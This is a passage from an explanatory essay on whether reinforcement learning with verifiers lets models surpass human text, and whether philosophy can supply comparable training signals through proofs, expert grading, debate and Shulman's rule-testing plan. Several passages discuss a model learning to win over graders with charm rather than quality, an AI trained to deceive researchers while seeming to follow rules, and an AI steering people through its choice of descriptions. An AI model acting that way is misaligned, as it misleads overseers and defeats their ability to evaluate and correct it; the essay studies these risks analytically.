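Researchers at Nvidia replied in 2025 with *ProRL*, short for prolonged reinforcement learning. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for much longer, on a wider mix of tasks that included logic puzzles. They reported that it beat its starting model across a range of values of $k$, including on some tasks where the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it got. Yue and colleagues didn't find this kind of result, plausibly because their runs were too short or their tasks too familiar. But the two studies used different models and problems, so neither refutes the other.

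The title of *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) contradicts the earlier paper almost word for word. A curriculum is a sequence of training tasks that usually runs from easier to harder. One reason to expect it to help is that training directly on a hard problem is nearly useless if the model solves it only once in 10,000 attempts. If practice on easier versions raises the rate to 5%, the model will start to learn from the hard problem too.

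### How much a long proof changes the question

Part of the disagreement is about what it means for an ability to be "already in" the base model. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that choosing words at random would eventually produce a correct solution, given an astronomical number of attempts. They answer that their base models succeeded within 128 or 1,024 attempts, a practical number. That is a reasonable answer for competition problems, whose solutions are fairly short.

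Long proofs may be different. Suppose a proof has 200 steps and the base model gets each step right 90% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete the proof about seven times in ten billion attempts. If RL raises the figure to 99% per step, the model will complete the proof about 13% of the time. The trained model uses no new kind of reasoning, because the base model could already do every step. But the base model would not have produced the proof in any practical number of attempts, so under pass@1,024 the proof would count as a problem that only the trained model can solve.

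So even if RL adds no new kinds of reasoning, as Yue and colleagues claim, it could still make proofs possible that were out of reach before. It isn't clear whether this happened with OpenAI's model. OpenAI has released neither the model nor its base model, so outsiders can't compare them, and the company hasn't said how much verifier-based training the model had. With access to both, researchers could ask the base model for thousands of attempts at the problems that the trained model solved. They could also calculate the probability the base model assigned to each step of the proofs, and see whether a few steps were far less likely than the rest.

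### What each answer means for the imitation ceiling

In the study by Yue and colleagues, the limit is what the base model can produce, which could be well above the human level. If they are right about OpenAI's model too, then its base model could already produce the steps of these proofs, though rarely, after learning mainly to predict human writing. Pretraining would then have given the model an ability that its sources lacked, so the imitation ceiling would be false for mathematics even before RL. RL with the verifier would have found that ability and made it reliable.

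If *ProRL* is right, the imitation ceiling might still hold for base models, and the extra ability would come from the practice that the verifier made possible, much as AlphaGo Zero's ability came from practice. As premise 3 of the argument implies, a model trained on human text would stay near the level of the people who wrote that text until it could learn from something other than their opinions.

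The two answers differ most for subjects without a verifier. A model might already be able to produce better philosophy than people have written but seldom do so, or it might lack that ability. Under either answer, pretraining on human text did not cap mathematical ability once a verifier was available.

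## Whether philosophy can supply a signal other than human text

According to premise 4 of the argument from imitation, philosophy has nothing like the rules of Go or a proof checker to score a model's attempts. People have proposed four substitutes. Developers could use proof checkers on the parts of philosophy that they can state formally, rely on reasoning skills that models learn in fields with checkable answers, or have people (and later models) grade philosophical work. The researcher Carl Shulman has suggested a more elaborate substitute, finding which rules of reasoning work best on questions with known answers and then applying those rules to philosophy.

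### Proving that principles conflict

Some results in philosophy are theorems. Impossibility proofs, which show that several attractive principles can't all be true, are among the most useful. In 2000, for example, the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that every theory of population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people, has at least one counterintuitive consequence.

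A simpler result, adapted from an argument by Derek Parfit, shows how such proofs work. The table describes three possible worlds. A welfare score above 0 means a life worth living.

| World | People and their welfare | Total welfare |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people at 100 | 100,000 |
| B | The same 1,000 people at 101, plus 1,000,000 others at 1 | 1,101,000 |
| Z | 1,001,000 people at 2 | 2,002,000 |

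Four principles sound plausible:

1. It is an improvement to make everyone better off and also add people whose lives are worth living.
2. Of two worlds with the same number of people, one is better if it has more total welfare and shares it equally.
3. If Z is better than B and B is better than A, then Z is better than A.
4. A huge population whose lives are barely worth living is not better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent.

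B is better than A by the first principle, Z is better than B by the second, and Z is better than A by the third. The fourth principle implies that Z is not better than A, so at least one of the four is false.

A proof checker can confirm that the principles conflict, but it can't determine which one to give up. Philosophers who judge outcomes by total welfare reject the fourth. Others reject the first, and a few reject the third.

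The proof still limits how confident you can be in the four principles. If at least one is false, the probabilities you give to each being false must add up to at least 1, so the probabilities you give to each being true can add up to at most 3. Someone who was 90% sure of each principle has a total of 3.6 and must bring the average down to 75% or less. This signal doesn't depend on the writers' opinions, because a model could discover that the principles can't all be true even if every author in the literature accepted all four.

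The proof applies only to the formal versions of the principles, and someone has to judge whether those match what people meant. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with voting systems in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. Whether a set of voting rules is inconsistent is a mathematical question, but they call it a conceptual question whether a formal definition of a fair vote captures what people mean by fairness. Conceptual questions, in their sense, have no accessible right answer and no agreed method, though people can still make progress on them by arguing.

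A checker also can't distinguish an important theorem from a trivial one. In an informal experiment, a writer on population ethics asked three sessions of Claude for new impossibility proofs in moral philosophy. The first proof showed that being uncertain between moral theories doesn't avoid Arrhenius's result, which the writer thought was fairly obvious. The second concerned systems that value both total welfare and relief for the people with the most severe complaints, but its result came entirely from how it defined a complaint. The third showed that five reasonable requirements for an AI agent can't all hold, which followed immediately from a theorem about societies that Amartya Sen proved in 1970.

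The writer checked the proofs only quickly. A commenter who looked more closely found that one proof introduced an axiom it never used and another had an "e.g." in what should have been an exact assumption. Lean would have forced Claude to replace the "e.g." with something definite, but it would have accepted the unused axiom. The commenter was surprised that models are so bad at formal philosophy when they are so good at mathematics, and suggested this might be because the training text contains little bad mathematical reasoning but a huge amount of bad philosophical reasoning. Three short sessions can't show what today's best systems could do, but they show what a developer would get by rewarding any valid proof.

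Developers could still train models on formal philosophy with a proof checker, as they do in mathematics. The models would probably become better than people at working out what follows from a set of principles. The commenter guessed that about 10% of papers in analytic philosophy contain a proof of some kind. The rest depend on judgments that no checker can make, such as Nozick's judgment that it would be wild for the man with two possible fathers to choose baseball.

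### Reasoning skill from checkable fields

Models might learn that judgment in other subjects. If Bentham's Bulldog's comparison with evolution holds, training on mathematics and forecasting could give them a general ability to reason that also works on philosophy. He adds that people know many things nobody can verify, such as that stars still exist after they move beyond the edge of the visible universe. He thinks AIs can probably copy whatever lets people know such things.

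A reader of Forethought's newsletter replied that nobody learned by pure thought that stars exist beyond the edge of the visible universe. We believe it because well-tested physics implies that the edge only limits which signals can reach us. If the reader is right, a model that has learned physics well will also be right about untestable claims that follow from physics. But no well-tested theory settles how many boxes to take in Newcomb's problem, because one-boxers and two-boxers make the same predictions. The reader thinks people also make moral progress by gathering evidence, but gives no example of an observation that settled a moral question.

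A more serious objection, which Bentham's Bulldog raises against his own suggestion, is that reasoning may only make beliefs more consistent. One person might resolve the conflict over worlds A, B and Z by rejecting the first principle, and another by rejecting the fourth. Each could then work out the consequences and remove every remaining contradiction, and they would still disagree about whether Z is better than A. A model that reasons better than either of them might hold either view, depending on where it started.

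Consistency rules out many combinations of views, and a system that had to reconcile thousands of judgments might have few left. Bentham's Bulldog also points out that some human intuitions are plain errors, as when people neglect the size of a problem because they can't picture large numbers. An AI that had learned to avoid this error in forecasting might also avoid it in ethics. But it could not determine from consistency alone which of the remaining views is true.

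Researchers can test for carried-over skill with philosophical questions that have right answers. In 2024 Oesterheld and several co-authors published a set of questions about problems like Newcomb's. Some, such as what causal decision theory recommends in a particular case, have answers that both supporters and opponents of the theory accept. Others ask which theory a model favours, and the answers can't show how skilled it is. A model can get every question of the first kind right and still have no good reason to prefer one theory to another.

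To make a harder test, Cooper and colleagues collected 951 critiques of 442 short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Models wrote about half of the critiques. Six experts rated the critiques from 0 to 1 on qualities such as clarity, correctness and how much they weakened the original argument, and gave each an overall score. Emery Cooper rated nearly all of them.

One of the texts claims to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The argument is that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique is that the first premise contains an "ought". This is mistaken, because you can report someone's moral belief without making a moral claim yourself. A better critique is that the second premise contains the moral claim, since anyone who says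 all her beliefs are true is endorsing her moral beliefs. Three experts gave the mistaken critique overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05, and the better one 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4 gave the mistaken one 0.9 and described the supposed error as a well-known fallacy. It may have recognised a familiar kind of objection without checking whether it applied to this argument.

To compare models with people, the researchers measured how far each rater's scores were from Cooper's first ratings, with lower numbers meaning closer agreement.

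| Expert | Critiques also rated by Cooper | Expert's distance from Cooper | GPT-5's distance from Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

GPT-5, the best model the researchers tested, was about 30% to 50% further from Cooper than the other experts were. They concluded that the top models were beginning to approach expert performance. That may be slightly generous, because models could do well by noticing style. Long critiques the researchers wrote were almost always strong, and critiques by models were disproportionately weak. By squared error, only a few leading models beat a judge that gave every critique the dataset's average score of just over 0.3. But GPT-5 is more than a year old, and stronger models have replaced it.

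The researchers also ranked models by how often they put two critiques of the same text in the wrong order, counting a mistake more heavily if Cooper's scores for the two were far apart. GPT-5's error score was 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random answers. Newer and larger models generally did better, and the ranking was roughly the same as on tests of other subjects. This suggests that general ability carries over to judging philosophical arguments.

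Letting a model write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, which developers call "thinking", made little difference. With thinking on, Claude Opus 4.1 improved from 0.090 to 0.086 and Claude Sonnet 4 worsened from 0.098 to 0.112, with an uncertainty of about 0.02 on each figure. The researchers' best guess is that developers train this skill mainly on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and that it doesn't carry over to conceptual questions.

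Most of their comparisons can't support that guess. Turning thinking on or off in Claude compares two ways of using the same trained network, so any benefit the whole network got from training on mathematics would appear in both scores. Four comparisons were between separately trained models, and the thinking version did slightly better in three of them, by at most 0.015. A better test would be to train one copy of a base model with a verifier on mathematics, leave another copy alone, and have both rate the same critiques.

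### Human graders and the ladder

Developers could also use Cooper's ratings as a training signal, rewarding a model for writing critiques that experts rate highly, much as they already train chatbots on people's preferences. Bentham's Bulldog proposes extending this over successive generations of models. Philosophers would grade the first models' answers, and developers would train those models until they were somewhat better than the philosophers. These models would then grade the next generation, which would grade the one after that. The graders would score how well an answer is argued, whether or not they agree with its conclusion. Bentham's Bulldog would also run several of these sequences in parallel and check whether they converge.

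The experts' ratings somewhat support the idea that people can grade arguments without agreeing on conclusions. Four raters separately scored the same 52 critiques, two others scored some of them, and the group then discussed their differences for seven or eight hours. They were told to change a score only for reasons related to the argument itself. Most of the original differences had come from reading the texts differently, and three large disagreements remained at the end. Some raters who held opposite views about whether a critique's conclusion was true still largely agreed on how strong the critique was.

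One of the three remaining disagreements was about how convincing a thought experiment was, the kind of disagreement that matters most for the ladder. The researchers admit that their intuitions influenced their ratings of such arguments, that people's intuitions are closely connected to the conclusions they favour, and that different raters might have produced different results. If the initial graders share a mistaken intuition, they will give lower marks to answers that conflict with it. The models they train will learn to do the same and will pass the mistake on when they grade the next generation. Parallel ladders won't expose the mistake if their initial graders all share it.

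Even graders with no shared bias can end up rewarding the wrong thing. Suppose an essay's mark $S$ is the sum of its quality $Q$ and its charm $E$, meaning anything that impresses the grader without making the essay better. If the two vary independently around an average of zero, following the standard bell curve, then the expected quality of an essay with mark $s$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[Q \mid S = s] = \frac{\sigma_Q^2}{\sigma_Q^2 + \sigma_E^2}\, s,$$

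where $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_E$ measure how much quality and charm vary between essays. If they vary equally, half of a high mark reflects quality. If charm varies three times as much, only a tenth does. The position is worse if charm comes at the expense of rigour. With charm still varying three times as much, a correlation below −1/3 means that the essays with the highest marks are worse than average.

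A model that gets better at writing may learn to win over graders faster than it learns to make better arguments. Dai, commenting on Carlsmith's essay, doubted that human ratings are safe against a system with superhuman ability to raise its score. He also thinks known methods of scalable oversight, which help people supervise work too hard for them to judge directly, look underwhelming so far and face special difficulties in philosophy. Carlsmith is more hopeful. He would have the best philosophers rate work they could not have written, then use AI to help people judge work that is beyond even those philosophers. He would also look inside models for signs of how they are reasoning, so that the signal doesn't depend only on how convincing the final text is.

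The ladder also assumes that judging good philosophy is easier than producing it. In mathematics this is usually true, since a proof can take years to find and minutes to check. A commenter in an online discussion of automated philosophy gave chess as a counterexample. To confirm that a move is best, you have to consider every reply, your best answer to each, and so on, which is as hard as finding the best move. Philosophy may have the same structure. An argument succeeds if every objection to it has a good answer, every objection to those answers has a good answer, and so on.

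Another commenter objected that knowledge of this kind would hardly be useful, because you can't generalise from an argument if your only reason for believing it is that you have tried every alternative. They asked for an example of useful existing knowledge that isn't much easier to verify than to discover.

The chess comparison is right about praising arguments but less convincing about criticising them. One strong reply is enough to refute a bad chess move, and players can usually follow that reply once they see it. Similarly, Nozick's case of the man with two possible fathers is easy to understand but was hard to think of. So graders can probably recognise a good objection much more easily than they can tell whether an argument has none. A model trained on their ratings might become excellent at finding flaws, but its positive conclusions would be less reliable.

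In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having AIs debate each other in front of a human judge, partly to exploit this difference. If each side picks its best reply at every turn, the judge has to follow only one line of argument instead of all of them. Cooper and colleagues note that debate has a known weakness in every subject and possibly a worse one in philosophy. A debater can make an argument so tangled that its opponent knows there is a mistake but can't point to it. The clarity rating in their dataset is partly meant to catch such arguments. Philosophy also has the problem Dai described, that any fixed number of rounds may be too few.

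### Shulman's plan

Shulman's plan uses a signal from outside philosophy and doesn't have anyone grade philosophical work directly. He described it in an interview for 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation.

1. Researchers write down rules for good reasoning in ordinary language. One rule might be to ask whether you would accept the same argument if it favoured the other political side. Another might be to state your hypothesis before you look at the data.
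2. They train AIs to follow different sets of rules. Anthropic's constitutional AI works in a similar way, with a model judging whether a response follows a written rule.
3. They test each set on questions with known answers and keep the one that does best. The set should be small and simple, because a huge rulebook could just list the answers.
4. They train an AI to deceive them while appearing to obey the rules, and improve the rules until deception fails and honest reasoning still succeeds.
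5. They apply the rules to questions that nobody can check.

Before the last step, researchers could test the rules on hard questions from the past. Shulman suggests, for example, giving the AI only the data available in 1900 and seeing whether it can predict quantum mechanics. He also cites evidence that simple rules can make a large difference. Perhaps half of the results in prestigious scientific journals hold up when other scientists repeat the study. Some journals now agree to publish a study based on its plan, before anyone knows the result, and these studies seem to hold up about as often as they should.

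The plan has a statistical problem, which is part of the reason for keeping the rules simple. Suppose researchers compare 1,000 sets of rules on 100 independent questions, and every set has a true accuracy of 60%. By chance alone, the best will score about 76%. Testing that set on new questions would reveal the error, but Shulman points out that history supplies only a limited number of large, independent questions. A model that has learned whether there was a recession in 2008 has also learned something about unemployment and health in the years that followed. He thinks questions about millions of separate lives could supply far more data, though they would test a different skill from predicting a scientific revolution.

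A bigger difficulty is that rules may perform equally well on checkable questions and still give different answers to philosophical ones. One-boxers and two-boxers, for example, agree about how much each choice in Newcomb's problem tends to pay. An AI that reasons causally about choices and one that reasons evidentially could therefore make identical forecasts, and testing those forecasts would not favour either. The same is probably true of many moral disagreements. Someone who thinks world Z is better than world A can be just as good at physics and economics as someone who thinks the opposite.

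Bentham's Bulldog calls Shulman's proposal arguably the most promising plan, but he worries that reasoning about checkable questions may mostly mean finding simple theories that fit the data, while finding the truth in ethics may also require the right starting intuitions. He would therefore combine the views of AIs that follow different successful sets of rules.

Two suggestions in the replies on Forethought's newsletter would strengthen the plan but bring back human judgment. One is to test the AIs on philosophical questions where people are already confident of the answer. The other is to consider whether the rules seem plausible, as well as their record. The reader who made the second suggestion pointed out that the first requires someone to decide which philosophical answers count as right, and that this requires a view about how to do philosophy.

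Shulman's plan should work best where a philosophical dispute depends partly on bad factual reasoning. His example is the old argument that women should be barred from certain professions because they didn't want to enter them. If that were true, a ban would have been pointless. An AI with good rules of reasoning would reject the argument whatever its moral views were. Many moral disputes involve false claims like this one, so the plan could improve people's answers a great deal without settling which basic principles are correct.

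### Whether philosophy is one science among others

In June 2023, Dai was suspicious of the idea that the same AI-based methods would happen to suit both science and philosophy. He wrote that people understand how science works much better than how philosophy works, and that the two seem to make progress in different ways, at least on the surface.

A commenter observed that Dai is good at both philosophy and technical work such as cryptography. Dai replied that many people are far better than he is at technical work but much worse at philosophy. Cryptographers have to be intelligent and careful, yet he hasn't found most of them to be especially good philosophers. He guesses that philosophy also requires good intuitions of some kind, but has little idea how to break that down further. This is only his impression, and many cryptographers may never have tried philosophy.

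The philosopher Timothy Williamson's view suggests the opposite. According to *Automating philosophy if Timothy Williamson is correct*, he thinks philosophy is, like mathematics, a science but not a natural science. It aims at knowledge, it progresses through small contributions by thousands of researchers, and its methods differ from those of other sciences no more than those sciences differ from each other. Theoretical physics may be closer to philosophy than to experimental physics. If Williamson is right, AIs that can do the other sciences should be able to do philosophy, and thousands of them could work on small parts of a problem at once. The post concludes, without much confidence, that Dai is more likely to be right. A shorter version six months earlier leaned towards Williamson.

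One commenter on the post replied that mathematics and science have formal theories of how they work, which are imperfect, but philosophy has nothing close. Mathematics has logic and set theory. Science has Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of learning from evidence that considers every hypothesis a computer could express and gives simpler ones more weight. The commenter thinks this understanding explains why people can make faster progress in mathematics and science and improve AI at them. That seems too strong as an account of recent AI. To train models on mathematics, developers needed a program that could tell right answers from wrong ones, but they didn't need Solomonoff induction.

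Critics of the earlier version said that calling philosophy a science doesn't settle anything. One found that nearly all the claims attributed to Williamson read just as well with "religion" in place of "philosophy". The same critic, like Carlsmith, thought the important difference is how little feedback philosophy gets.

Even if Williamson is entirely right about how philosophers work, the problem of training could remain. If philosophers use much the same methods as mathematicians, a model that has learned to use those methods well in mathematics is more likely to use them well in philosophy. But the model learned to do so by practising with a verifier. Sharing methods with mathematics doesn't give philosophy a verifier, so a small error in how the model applies them to philosophy could go uncorrected.

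### Forecasts

Carlsmith thinks sufficiently advanced AIs will probably be capable of human-like philosophy by default, meaning philosophy that people would endorse on reflection. His main reason is that a superintelligence, an AI far better than people at everything, would know better than humans themselves how they would extend their ideas to unfamiliar cases. This is nearly true by definition, and it doesn't show that an AI will be good at philosophy as soon as it is superhuman at mathematics and programming. Carlsmith accepts that the timing may matter a great deal, because people will want help with philosophical questions before superintelligence arrives.

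Carlsmith worries more about disposition, which is whether an AI that can do this kind of philosophy will do it. An AI might know exactly what people would count as manipulation if they thought about it carefully, and still act on some other idea of manipulation. It also can't always rely on asking them, because if it can predict which descriptions of a situation will get a yes and which will get a no, its choice of description already influences the answer. Carlsmith sees disposition as mostly the familiar problem of getting a capable system to do good work. He allows that it may be harder in philosophy, because the work is harder to evaluate and there may be no objectively correct method for training to find.

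The writer Will Aldred puts the chance that a superintelligence will be philosophically competent by default, meaning without special effort from its developers, at 30 to 40%. He counts an AI as competent if it wouldn't cause an existential catastrophe through philosophical incompetence, and he assumes that its developers have succeeded in making it try to do what people want. Aldred relies mainly on Dai's arguments. He also cites OpenAI's o1, a 2024 reasoning model that improved on its predecessor much more in subjects such as calculus and chemistry than in essay writing, where right answers are harder to define.

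Aldred was replying to someone who expected AIs to have some philosophical competence by the time they approach superintelligence, meaning the ability to reason about difficult questions that have factual answers nobody can yet test. Developers could select for this ability by training AIs on simpler cases with known answers. The same person made no such prediction about questions with no factual answer, including the foundations of ethics. This distinction explains some of the disagreement between optimists and pessimists, since Shulman's plan has a plausible signal for the first kind of question and a much weaker one for the second.

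Bentham's Bulldog estimates a chance of about 60%, with no date given, that AIs will meet the more demanding standard of finding the right answers to the main moral questions. He isn't sure that general superintelligence would bring this ability, but he thinks AIs will probably get closer to the right answers than people do even if they don't find them.

Bentham's Bulldog's figure and Aldred's are compatible, because Aldred's is about what will happen if developers make no special effort and Bentham's Bulldog's is about what is possible if they do. An AI could also meet Aldred's standard but not Bentham's Bulldog's, by recognising how uncertain it is and avoiding irreversible decisions. Both figures are personal judgments about systems that don't exist yet, and neither writer has a record of similar predictions by which to judge them.
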